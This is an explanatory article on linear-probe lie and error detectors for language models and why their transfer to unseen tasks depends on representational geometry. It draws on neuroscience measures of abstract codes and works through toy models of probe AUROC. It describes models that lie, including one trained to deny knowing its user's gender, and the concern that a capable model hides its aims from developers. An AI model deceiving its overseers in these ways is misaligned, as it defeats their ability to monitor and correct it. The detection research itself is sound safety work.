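# The representational geometry a lie or error detector needs to transfer to unseen tasks

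## What lie and error detectors read, and why new tasks are a problem

A lie detector for a language model estimates whether the model is asserting something it believes to be false. An error detector estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. Some detectors use the model's outputs, such as its answers to follow-up questions, while others use the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call the probe the most commonly proposed technique. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal numbers for labeled examples and then apply to unlabeled ones. Probes tend to do well on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but on other tasks their results range from nearly as good to worse than chance.

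### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates each token's vector using only that vector and those of earlier tokens. In most current designs, a layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, it holds 8,192 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

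Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that truth should show up in these vectors because a model is trained to predict text, and it predicts better if it tracks whether statements are true. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth" a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while after the true version a writer is likely to move on to other planets.

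Information flows only forward through the text, so what a detector can read depends on which token it looks at. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is round": the vector over "The" cannot encode whether the claim is true, while the vector over "round" can. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, a prompt that ended by placing Chicago in Canada and asked for TRUE or FALSE. They then swapped in single activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Swaps over the city's name moved the answer towards TRUE, as expected, and so did swaps over the statement's last word and its full stop. The activations over those last two tokens therefore contain information about the whole statement that the model uses to answer. For this reason, Marks and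 Tegmark trained their probes on the activation over the full stop.

### How to train a linear probe

Researchers run the model on labeled statements and store one activation vector xᵢ for each, along with its label yᵢ, which is 1 if the detector should flag the case and 0 otherwise. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, called the probe direction, and a threshold t. It scores an activation x by its projection w·x and flags the case if the score exceeds t. The points where w·x = t form a flat boundary through the space of activations.

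Three recipes for w are common. The difference of means points from the average unflagged case to the average flagged one:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, that is, that minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ + b) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·xᵢ + b)) ]

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for the way activations scatter within each class, which the covariance matrix C records:

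w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In a two-dimensional example of this correction, the flagged cases lie 2 units further along the first axis and no further along the second. The noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate and separates the classes by 2 standard deviations. LDA gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), which subtracts part of the second coordinate. This cancels much of the noise in the first, so the classes end up 3.3 standard deviations apart. On a new task that differs only in having uncorrelated noise, the same difference-of-means probe still separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, but the LDA probe separates them by less than 1.6, because subtracting the second coordinate now only adds noise.

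Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. Switching to logistic regression does not necessarily avoid the correction, because they prove that it finds the same direction as LDA when data are unlimited and the two classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance. In practice, the methods often perform similarly. The abstract of the 2023 version of *The Geometry of Truth* reports that the difference of means generalizes better than the other methods, while the revised paper reports that it generalizes about as well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of all three across domains and chose logistic regression.

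### AUROC, and what a value below 0.5 means

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The two exceptions pair the lies at 0.6 and 0.4 with the honest answer at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what a random ranking would give.

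If the sign of every score is reversed, the lie scores higher in only two of the nine pairs and the AUROC drops to 0.22, although the scores hold as much information as before. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a different failure from one near 0.5, because the probe has found a real difference between the classes but ranks them the wrong way round. Ying and colleagues, for example, paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted the true statements as lies because they broke what the user expected. The resulting probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as would be expected if it had picked up plain truth with the labels swapped. Flipping its sign would give about 0.72, but knowing that it needs flipping requires labels from the new task, which the detector was supposed to work without.

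AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7b had written itself, the ranking carried over better than the threshold. One version had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the default threshold of 0.5. With a threshold near 0.88, chosen using a labelled 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

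### Statement truth, own error and lies

Papers on "truth", "hallucination" and "deception" probes cover three different targets. Statement truth is a property of a text, whoever wrote it. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", an example from Marks and Tegmark, is false, but a model that merely reads it has neither made a mistake nor lied. Own error concerns the model's answers. When Azaria and Mitchell had an early version of GPT-4 complete "Pluto is the smallest", it wrongly continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". A lie also depends on what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to act on the belief that its user is a woman. When translating into French, the model used feminine forms for the user. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning before answering that it should deny knowing, then told the user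 it had no information about it.

The Pluto answer seems to be a sincere mistake, so an error detector should flag it but a lie detector should not. Smith and colleagues add the case of a model that is wrong about an event because its training data stop too early. They would not expect a detector of known falsehoods to flag that answer.

A statement can also deceive without being false. In *Bronston v. United States*, which Berger (2026) cites in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, a witness was asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He replied truthfully that his company had had one, which hid the fact that he had had personal accounts too. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For the question of which industry Broadcom operates in, the misleading truth is that it originally manufactured LEDs. A truth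 probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading truths and 23% of the honest answers. After training on statements inside a short dialogue, the probe flagged 74% of the misleading truths and only 7% of the honest answers. It was evidently responding to more than falsity, but perhaps only to how poorly an answer fits its question, since many of the misleading answers fit poorly.

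Definitions of a lie vary too. Marks and Tegmark exclude false answers that the prompt asked for, which they treat as mere compliance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. A probe's labels are a better guide than its name to what it was trained to detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and notes that some presented as deception probes are in effect trained as lie detectors. Azaria and Mitchell's title includes "lying", but their labels record whether a sentence is true.

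### Why a detector has to work on tasks it has not seen

An answer key already shows which answers are wrong, so an error detector is most useful on questions without one. The detector must therefore learn from questions of a different kind that do have answer keys.

The first difficulty in detecting lies is labeling them. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gathered about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the contradictions. About a quarter of the labels changed. Smith and colleagues explain why such labels are unreliable. A false answer may be a trained reflex rather than part of a plan. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part without intending to deceive anyone. The prompt may also have changed what the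 model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been honest.

Better checks on what a model believes help, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie. As Cooney and colleagues point out, test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. The case that worries safety researchers most, a highly capable model that conceals its aims from its developers, has no labelled examples, so a detector for it has to train on other lies and transfer. Cooney and colleagues tested one such transfer, from lies requested in a prompt to lies instilled by training. For the three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest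 answers, with 0.5 as chance) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A signal this weak may still help an auditor who has other tools, but it cannot support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal, with 95% probability".

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether probes transfer to new tasks. In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers (small neural networks, not linear probes) on true and false statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth. In the version they published that December, average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. By the end of June, Levinstein and Herrmann had got similar results with the method on a larger model, but most of their probes scored below chance on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark, who first posted their paper in October, responded with cleaner datasets. In the larger LLaMA-2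 models, their probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with more than 95% accuracy. Later groups reported near-orthogonal probe directions for different tasks, and poor transfer between tasks when probes were meant to detect the model's own wrong answers. Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are right, because the same model contains some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one.

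A lie or error detector can generalize only if there is some regularity inside the model. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies might be lies by any outside standard, but a probe that had learned to spot a few of them from the table's internals would have no basis for spotting the next. Real language models are not tables, and how much regularity they have is an empirical question. For a linear probe, the position of the activations also matters. Each task's true cases form one cloud of points in activation space and its false cases form another, and training places a flat boundary between the true and false clouds of the training tasks. A new task adds two more clouds. The probe transfers only if these fall on the same sides of the boundary as the earlier true and false clouds, which depends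 on where they lie relative to the earlier ones. Neuroscientists who decode variables from recorded neurons face the same problem, and call a code abstract when a linear decoder still works in conditions left out of its training.

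## How neuroscience measures an abstract code

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues developed a test for abstract codes in neural recordings from monkeys (*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, 2020). They treated the firing rates of a group of neurons over a period of time as a vector, with one number per neuron, and trained linear decoders (which AI researchers call probes) on these vectors. The geometry of a code is the arrangement of the points that represent different conditions, such as different pictures seen under different rules.

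### A task with a hidden context

Two monkeys held down a button while one of four familiar fractal images appeared on a screen for half a second. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a liquid reward for only two of the images. For the others, it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action switched for all four images and the reward switched for two of them, without warning, and further switches followed throughout the session. The context is the set of rules in force. In the trials that Bernardi and colleagues analyzed, nothing on the screen indicated the context, so a monkey could learn of a switch only from the outcomes of its responses.

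Right after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance. But after seeing one image under the new rules, they responded correctly more often than not to images they had not yet seen under those rules. This suggests that they inferred the context, although Bernardi and colleagues point out that memorizing a large table of trial sequences could produce the same behavior.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of three binary variables: context, action and value (whether a correct response earns a reward). There are 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four. Each division, called a balanced dichotomy, is a variable that a decoder might be able to read. Three of the 35 are context, value and action, and most of the others have no natural name. Testing all 35 shows whether the variables that matter for the task stand out from the rest.

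The team recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus (a structure involved in memory), 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They could record only a few at a time, so they assembled each vector by taking each neuron's spike count from a randomly chosen trial of the same condition. This discards correlations between the noise in different neurons. Researchers who study language models can read a whole activation at once, so they keep these correlations, and using them through LDA has both benefits and risks.

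### Three measures

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a decoder's accuracy on conditions it was not trained on. To compute it for context, Bernardi and colleagues set aside one of the four conditions in each context and trained a linear decoder on the other six. They tested it on trials from the two missing conditions, repeated this for all 16 ways of choosing the two, and averaged the results. Ordinary decoding accuracy is also measured on held-out trials, but these come from the same eight conditions as the training trials and differ from them only by noise. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the same 35 dichotomies and the same split to language models.

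A CCGP above 0.5 can occur by chance, because the missing conditions may happen to fall on the correct sides of the boundary. To measure this effect, Bernardi and colleagues built a geometric random model. They moved the center of each condition's cloud of points to a random position, rescaled the positions to keep the total variance between centers, and shuffled the neuron labels separately within each cloud to preserve the general shape of its noise. A decoder can typically still read the variables from such an arrangement, but any generalization to the missing conditions is due to chance. The researchers counted a variable as abstract if its CCGP was more than two standard deviations above chance, which they estimated from many such arrangements.

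The parallelism score (PS) needs no decoder. It compares the directions in which a variable moves the activity in different conditions. For a dichotomy of eight conditions, the steps are to pair each condition on one side with one on the other, draw the vector between the two mean activities in each pair, and scale each vector to length 1. This gives four coding directions v₁ to v₄. The average cosine over the six pairs of directions is

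(1/6) Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

The average equals 1 if all four directions are parallel and is near 0 if they are unrelated. There are 24 ways to pair the conditions, and the parallelism score (PS) is the highest average across these pairings. Bernardi and colleagues took the maximum to avoid assuming which conditions belong together. For example, the best partner for an image in one context could be the same image in the other context or a different image with the same value.

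Taking a maximum raises the score expected by chance, so the chance baseline has to take the maximum too. For PS, Bernardi and colleagues computed this baseline by shuffling the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, and recomputing the score 1,000 times. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) avoids the maximum by pairing only conditions that agree on every other variable.

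Shattering dimensionality (SD) is the average ordinary decoding accuracy over all 35 dichotomies. A high SD means that a linear decoder could read almost any grouping of the conditions, including arbitrary ones. CCGP and PS instead measure how well the code for one particular variable generalizes across conditions.

### Four geometries

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains these measures with four stimuli: a circle and a triangle, each in red or blue. The only three balanced dichotomies are shape, color, and the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two, which groups the red circle with the blue triangle and the red triangle with the blue circle. CCGP for shape is the accuracy of a shape decoder trained on one color and tested on the other.

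Bernardi and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such points can lie:

- In a random geometry, each condition has its own unrelated position. With many neurons, the vectors are close to orthogonal. A decoder can separate any grouping, but what it learns from red stimuli is of no use for blue ones.
- In a clustered geometry, all circles lie together and all triangles lie together. Shape carries over perfectly, but the code has lost color.
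- In a factorized geometry, the points are the corners of a rectangle. Shape moves the activity along one side and color along the other, so both variables carry over.
- In a distorted square, one or more corners have moved out of the plane. If they have moved far enough but not too far, both variables still carry over and XOR becomes decodable too.

Suppose three neurons respond to the red circle with (0, 0, 0), to the red triangle with (1, 0, 0), to the blue circle with (0, 1, 0) and to the blue triangle with (1, 1, 0). Changing the shape from circle to triangle adds (1, 0, 0) for either color, so the PS for shape is 1. A shape decoder trained on the red stimuli places its boundary where the first coordinate is 0.5, which also separates the blue circle from the blue triangle. But no linear decoder can read XOR, which groups the red circle with the blue triangle and the red triangle with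 the blue circle. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a flat boundary separating the pairs would need to have that point on both sides.

Suppose the response to the blue triangle is now (1, 1, 0.5). The coding direction for shape is still (1, 0, 0) in red but becomes (1, 0, 0.5) in blue, and the cosine between the two is 0.89. Decoders trained on either color still classify the other without error. XOR is now decodable too, because the score 4z − x − y, where x, y and z are the three coordinates, is 0 for the red circle and the blue triangle and −1 for the other two. But the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the two XOR groups is only 0.24, compared with 1 between the two shapes, so moderate noise would hide XOR and leave shape readable.

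Moving the same corner further, to (1, 1, 1), lowers PS to 0.71 and brings CCGP close to failure. A shape decoder trained on blue stimuli has the weight vector (1, 0, 1) and a threshold of 1. It gives the red triangle a score of exactly 1, so with a little noise it misclassifies the triangle half the time. The red circle scores 0, so the decoder still ranks the red triangle above it, and the AUROC remains perfect without noise. If the corner moves further, the decoder misclassifies the red triangle every time but still ranks the two red shapes correctly.

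| Geometry | Responses to red circle, red triangle, blue circle, blue triangle | PS for shape | CCGP for shape | A linear decoder can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0), (0,0,0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | shape, color, XOR |
| Clustered | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,0,0), (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | shape |
| Factorized | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | shape, color |
| Distorted, corner at 0.5 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0.5) | 0.89 | 1 | shape, color, XOR |
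| Distorted, corner at 1 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,1) | 0.71 | 0.88 | shape, color, XOR |

The textbook chapter in Gershman Lab's *Generalization, geometry, and causality* expresses the distortion as a formula. A factorized code is a sum f(x) + g(e), where x is the input and e is the context. Adding an interaction term, εψ(x, e), makes every dichotomy separable if the conditions' vectors are linearly independent, and the coding directions stay nearly parallel as long as ε is small. In the example, the interaction is the third coordinate, which is nonzero only for a blue triangle. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes a similar change as a twist of the plane, which adds a new axis equal to the product of the two original ones.

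PS and CCGP usually agree, but Bernardi and colleagues list several ways parallel directions can fail to generalize well. The noise may tilt the decoder's boundary, or the test conditions may lie so much closer together than the training conditions that the noise hides the difference between them. The square may also have sheared into a parallelogram. For instance, if color adds (0.8, 1, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0), the coding directions for shape remain parallel and PS remains 1. But the blue circle now has a first coordinate of 0.8, so a decoder trained on red stimuli classifies it as a triangle, and accuracy on blue stimuli is only 50%.

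Taking the maximum over pairings can also hide a reversal. Suppose a single neuron's response is 0 to the red circle, 1 to the red triangle, 0.8 to the blue circle and 0.2 to the blue triangle. The response increases from circle to triangle in red but decreases in blue, so a decoder trained on one color misclassifies both stimuli of the other. But pairing the red triangle with the blue circle and the blue triangle with the red circle makes both differences +0.2, so PS is 1. Anyone who applies PS to known tasks should therefore pair the true and false cases of the same task instead of searching for the best match.

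### What the recordings showed

Bernardi and colleagues first analyzed a 900-millisecond window that ended before the neurons could respond to the new image. In this window, a monkey could benefit from tracking the context and what had happened on the last trial. In all three brain areas, decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies, but very few had a CCGP above chance. Context and the previous trial's value were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the two frontal areas, but in the hippocampus it was decodable without being abstract.

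The two measures differed most clearly after the new image, when ordinary decoding accuracy for context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 0.9 but CCGP was at chance. Before the image, context in the anterior cingulate cortex had similar decoding accuracy but a CCGP of about 0.8. Ordinary accuracy therefore can't show which of these codes carries over to new conditions. Likewise, testing a truth probe only on held-out statements from its own dataset can't show whether it carries over to new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that context may have lost its abstract form after the image because the monkey has to combine image and context to choose an action, which mixes the two nonlinearly. They did not have enough neurons to test this.

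Fascianelli and colleagues found a similar gap between two monkeys that were equally accurate at another task. A picture signaled whether to stay with their previous choice or shift to the alternative. While the picture was on the screen, the rule was the variable with the highest CCGP in one monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In the other monkey, the rule was decodable but its CCGP was at chance, and the shape of the picture was abstract instead. The researchers then found matching differences in the monkeys' reaction times. Good performance on a task therefore does not guarantee an abstract code for the variable that determines the correct answer.

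The code was complex even though it contained abstract variables. SD in the window before the image was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and it rose to 0.88 or 0.89 after the image. Bernardi and colleagues compared the recordings with simulated, perfectly factorized codes, in which the eight conditions are the corners of a box. They adjusted the lengths of the box's sides until the CCGP for context, value and action matched the recordings. None of the 100 simulations for each area reached the measured SD. The recorded geometry was therefore closer to a distorted box, with a few variables that carry over to new conditions and many more that can be decoded but do not carry over. In a code like this, it is easy to find a direction that separates the training examples, but most such directions will not work elsewhere.

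To connect the geometry with behavior, the researchers trained decoders for context on correct trials and compared their performance on other correct trials and on trials where the monkey made a mistake. On mistakes, CCGP was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by 0.07 in each of the frontal areas, and all three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, but the drop was not significant in any area. This seems to show that mistakes go with a loss of abstraction and not with a loss of information, but the evidence against a loss of information is weak. The estimates of ordinary accuracy were about three times as noisy as those of CCGP, and in the frontal areas the two measures fell by nearly the same amount.

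Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report, from images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8, whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the second hidden layer, nearly all of the 35 dichotomies were decodable, with an SD of 0.96, but only the two that the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance. Nothing in the images groups 1 with 3 or 2 with 4, so the abstract format must have come from the training. The measures can therefore identify the variables a network was trained on, at least in a small network where the experimenters already know them.

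High CCGP does not prove that the decoder has learned the intended variable. In a commentary on the paper, Walters (2020) asked how the analysis separates context from time, since all the images of one context appear in the same block of trials. The context switched repeatedly, so a slow drift over the session is an unlikely explanation, but anything else that accompanies the variable in every condition will generalize just as well as the variable itself. For example, if the lies in every dataset were longer than the honest answers, a detector that had learned only length would have a high CCGP.

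### Scores below chance

Where the two classes are equally common, a decoder's accuracy is

½ + ½ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

A misplaced threshold can make the two rates equal, which reduces accuracy to 0.5, but it cannot reduce accuracy further as long as positive cases tend to have higher scores. An accuracy well below 0.5 therefore suggests that the ranking is reversed, as does an AUROC well below 0.5.

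In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus of 21 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients used a joystick to chase fleeing squares, called prey, around a screen. Many trials had two prey, and the patient could choose which to pursue. The researchers trained a linear decoder to tell from the neurons' activity whether the patient's avatar was on the left or right of the screen, then applied it without retraining to activity sorted by the position of each prey. Accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the patient caught and 0.32 for the other one. Both were far outside the range produced by shuffled labels.

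Chericoni and colleagues compare the maps for the avatar and the unchosen prey to photographic negatives, and count the reversed result as a form of generalization. The positions are related, but using this relation requires labels from the new condition, as with the reversed probe of Ying and colleagues. Averaging the scores would hide the reversal, because the mean of 0.73 and 0.32 is 0.53, which is close to chance. CCGP is by definition an average over held-out conditions, so a value near 0.5 is hard to interpret without the separate scores.

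The reversal could occur even if the hippocampus does not store a mirrored map of the unchosen prey. For this test, the researchers averaged the recorded firing rates at each position of each prey, but the positions of objects in a chase are unlikely to be independent. The avatar has to close in on the prey it is chasing, so if the other prey tended to be on the opposite side of the screen, neurons that tracked only the avatar would produce the same pattern of scores.

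Scores below chance can also arise when the variable has no consistent code of its own. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained monkeys on a task in which the XOR of a color and a shape predicted a reward. They compared the recordings with a model whose neurons respond strongly only to the XOR. In this model, a decoder trained on squares can learn to tell blue from green because only the blue squares are rewarded. Among diamonds, only the green ones are rewarded, so the decoder's answers are reversed. CCGP for color is therefore below chance, even though a decoder trained on all the conditions could not read color. A truth probe could give reversed answers for the same reason if it had learned a combination of truth and another variable, such as whether a statement agrees with what the prompt asked for.

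### New combinations and new tasks

The conditions that CCGP leaves out are new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times before the recordings. They assume that success on such conditions predicts success on conditions new to the animal, and consider this reasonable when the new conditions are not too different from familiar ones.

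There is a second gap, which matters more for a detector. In the monkey experiment, each missing condition is a new combination of values that the decoder has already met separately. It has seen both contexts, both actions and both reward values, though never in that combination. In a factorized code, the other conditions even determine where the missing one must lie:

blue triangle = red triangle + blue circle − red circle

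With the coordinates above, this gives (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0), which is correct. But if the next stimuli are green, the four known points don't determine the position of the green circle or the green triangle. The difference between them might lie along the same shape direction as before, along its reverse, or along a new direction, and the red and blue stimuli would have the same PS and CCGP in each case.

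An unseen task is a new value in this sense. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities and numbers, both affirmative and negated, could pass a CCGP test on negated statements about numbers. This would show that truth has a consistent direction across those topics and forms, but it would be only indirect evidence about medical questions. Leaving out a whole topic at a time comes closer to the real problem, but the result still covers only the topics the researcher had, and a new topic may differ from all of them.

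Some neuroscience work tests generalization to new values, not just new combinations of familiar ones. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, use a measure almost identical to CCGP for continuous variables. They train a classifier on one half of the range of values and test it on the other half. Continuous values have an order, so "further in the same direction" has a clear meaning, but tasks such as geography, arithmetic and medical diagnosis do not lie along a known scale. In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues gave their monkeys new stimuli governed by the same XOR rule, and the neural code reorganized so that the new and familiar conditions lay along a shared axis. This also tests new values, but it suggests that some of the alignment came from learning after the new stimuli appeared. A detector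 with fixed weights, applied to a model that is no longer learning, would not benefit from this.

A theory of transfer to new tasks needs an assumption about what the tasks have in common. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024), Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung assume that all tasks are yes-or-no questions about the same underlying variables, which a linear readout answers from neural activity. They derive a formula for the readout's error. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, lists the four properties of the code that the formula depends on: how closely the activity tracks the underlying variables, how many dimensions it spans, how separate the directions of different variables are, and how well the signal is separated from the noise. The formula predicted generalization in artificial networks and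 in recordings from rats and monkeys. To apply it to a lie or error detector, one would first have to know that the old and new tasks depend on the same underlying variable, which high scores on the old tasks alone cannot establish.

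## From geometry to a probe's score on an unseen task

A probe trained on one task may rank cases from a new task almost perfectly, no better than chance, or almost perfectly backwards, even if both tasks depend on the same underlying variable. The result depends on the probe direction, the difference between the two classes in the new task, and the noise around them.

### A formula for AUROC

For any task, let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the mean activation of the cases a detector should flag, such as lies, minus the mean activation of the others. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations around their class means, averaged over the two classes. Σ is the matrix C from the LDA recipe.

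For a random flagged case x₁ and a random unflagged case x₀, the AUROC is the chance that w·x₁ − w·x₀ is positive. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), this difference does too. Its mean is w·δ, and its variance is the sum of the score variances in the two classes, 2wᵀΣw. A Gaussian quantity with mean m and standard deviation σ is positive with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Therefore

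AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove the formula in this way and describe it as a textbook result. It is easier to use in terms of the separation

d = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

which is the number of standard deviations between the average scores of the two classes. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2). A separation of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98, and negative separations give the mirror-image values below 0.5. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the LDA probe would have an AUROC of 0.99 on its training task and 0.87 on the new one, while the difference of means would have 0.92 on both.

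Only the scores have to be Gaussian, not the activations. A score is a sum of thousands of small contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte checked the shape of the score distributions in three language models. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is and equals 0 for a bell curve, was between −0.5 and 0.5 in 73% of cases. Most of the distributions with unusually heavy tails came from a dataset in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

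When a probe is applied to an unseen task, w comes from the old tasks, while δ and Σ come from the new one. If w is orthogonal to δ, the probe can't rank the two classes, however far apart they are. Any part of w orthogonal to δ doesn't help distinguish the classes but still picks up noise.

### Shared and task-specific parts

A toy model shows how much this matters. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from a published study. Suppose that the difference between flagged and unflagged cases in task i is

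δᵢ = g + sᵢ

where g is the same in every task and sᵢ occurs only in task i. All these vectors are at right angles to each other. Let g have length 1 and each sᵢ length 2, so that the larger part of the difference is specific to the task. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension, and there is enough training data to estimate the class means exactly. With equal noise in all dimensions, LDA and the difference of means give the same direction.

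A probe trained on task 1 has w = g + s₁. On task 1, w·δ₁ = 1 + 4 = 5. The length of w is √5, so the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5 × √5 = 1.12. The separation is 4.47 and the AUROC is 0.999. On task 2, only the shared part g contributes to the signal, so w·δ₂ = 1. The noise is unchanged, and s₁ still contributes four fifths of its variance. The separation therefore falls to 0.89 and the AUROC to 0.74.

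Training on several tasks helps because the task-specific parts average out. If each of n tasks has the same number of examples, half of them flagged, the difference of means is g plus the average of the sᵢ. The squared length of that average is 4/n. The separation is then 2√(1 + 4/n) on the training tasks and 2/√(1 + 4/n) on a new one.

| Training tasks | AUROC on the training tasks | AUROC on a new task |
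|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| no limit | 0.92 | 0.92 |

As the number of training tasks grows, the probe gets worse on those tasks and better on new ones. Choosing between probes by their AUROC on held-out examples from the training tasks would therefore select the one that transfers worst. The limit of 0.92 depends only on the length of g relative to the noise. If g were half as long, the limit would be 0.76, regardless of the number of training tasks. Raising the limit would require reading activations where the shared part is larger or the noise smaller, for example at another layer or token.

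The tasks' specific parts can also be related. If the second task's specific part is the exact reverse of the first's, then δ₁ = g + s and δ₂ = g − s. For a probe trained on task 1, w·δ₂ = 1 − 4 = −3, which gives a separation of −2.68 and an AUROC of 0.03. The probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, even though both tasks contain the shared direction g. Training on both tasks cancels s and leaves w = g, which has an AUROC of 0.92 on each of them and on any further task that contains g.

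A partial reversal is enough to invert the ranking. For a probe trained on task 1, w·δ₂ = |g|² + s₁·s₂, so the ranking is inverted whenever s₁·s₂ is below −|g|². With the lengths used here, this happens when the cosine between the two specific parts is below −0.25.

Two tasks can have something in common even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other, or gives inverted scores on it. Ying and colleagues make the same point about real models. Their single-task probes failed to transfer between some datasets, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on those. The choice of training tasks also matters. In the toy model, training on two tasks with opposite specific parts gives a better detector for new tasks than training on ten unrelated ones (0.92 compared with 0.88).

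The model's main simplification is that each part of the difference belongs either to every task or to only one. Real models also contain directions that work in several domains but not all, as Ying and colleagues found by removing one domain's directions at a time and retraining. Whether a direction counts as shared therefore depends on which tasks are included.

### Why a fixed threshold can fail

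Tasks differ in their overall mean activation as well as in the difference between their classes. For example, activations for arithmetic problems lie in a different place from activations for medical questions, whether or not the answers are right. If the activations shift by a vector v between the old task and the new one, every score shifts by w·v. AUROC stays the same because it compares scores within one task. But accuracy can fall sharply if the threshold was chosen on the old task, because the threshold doesn't shift with the scores.

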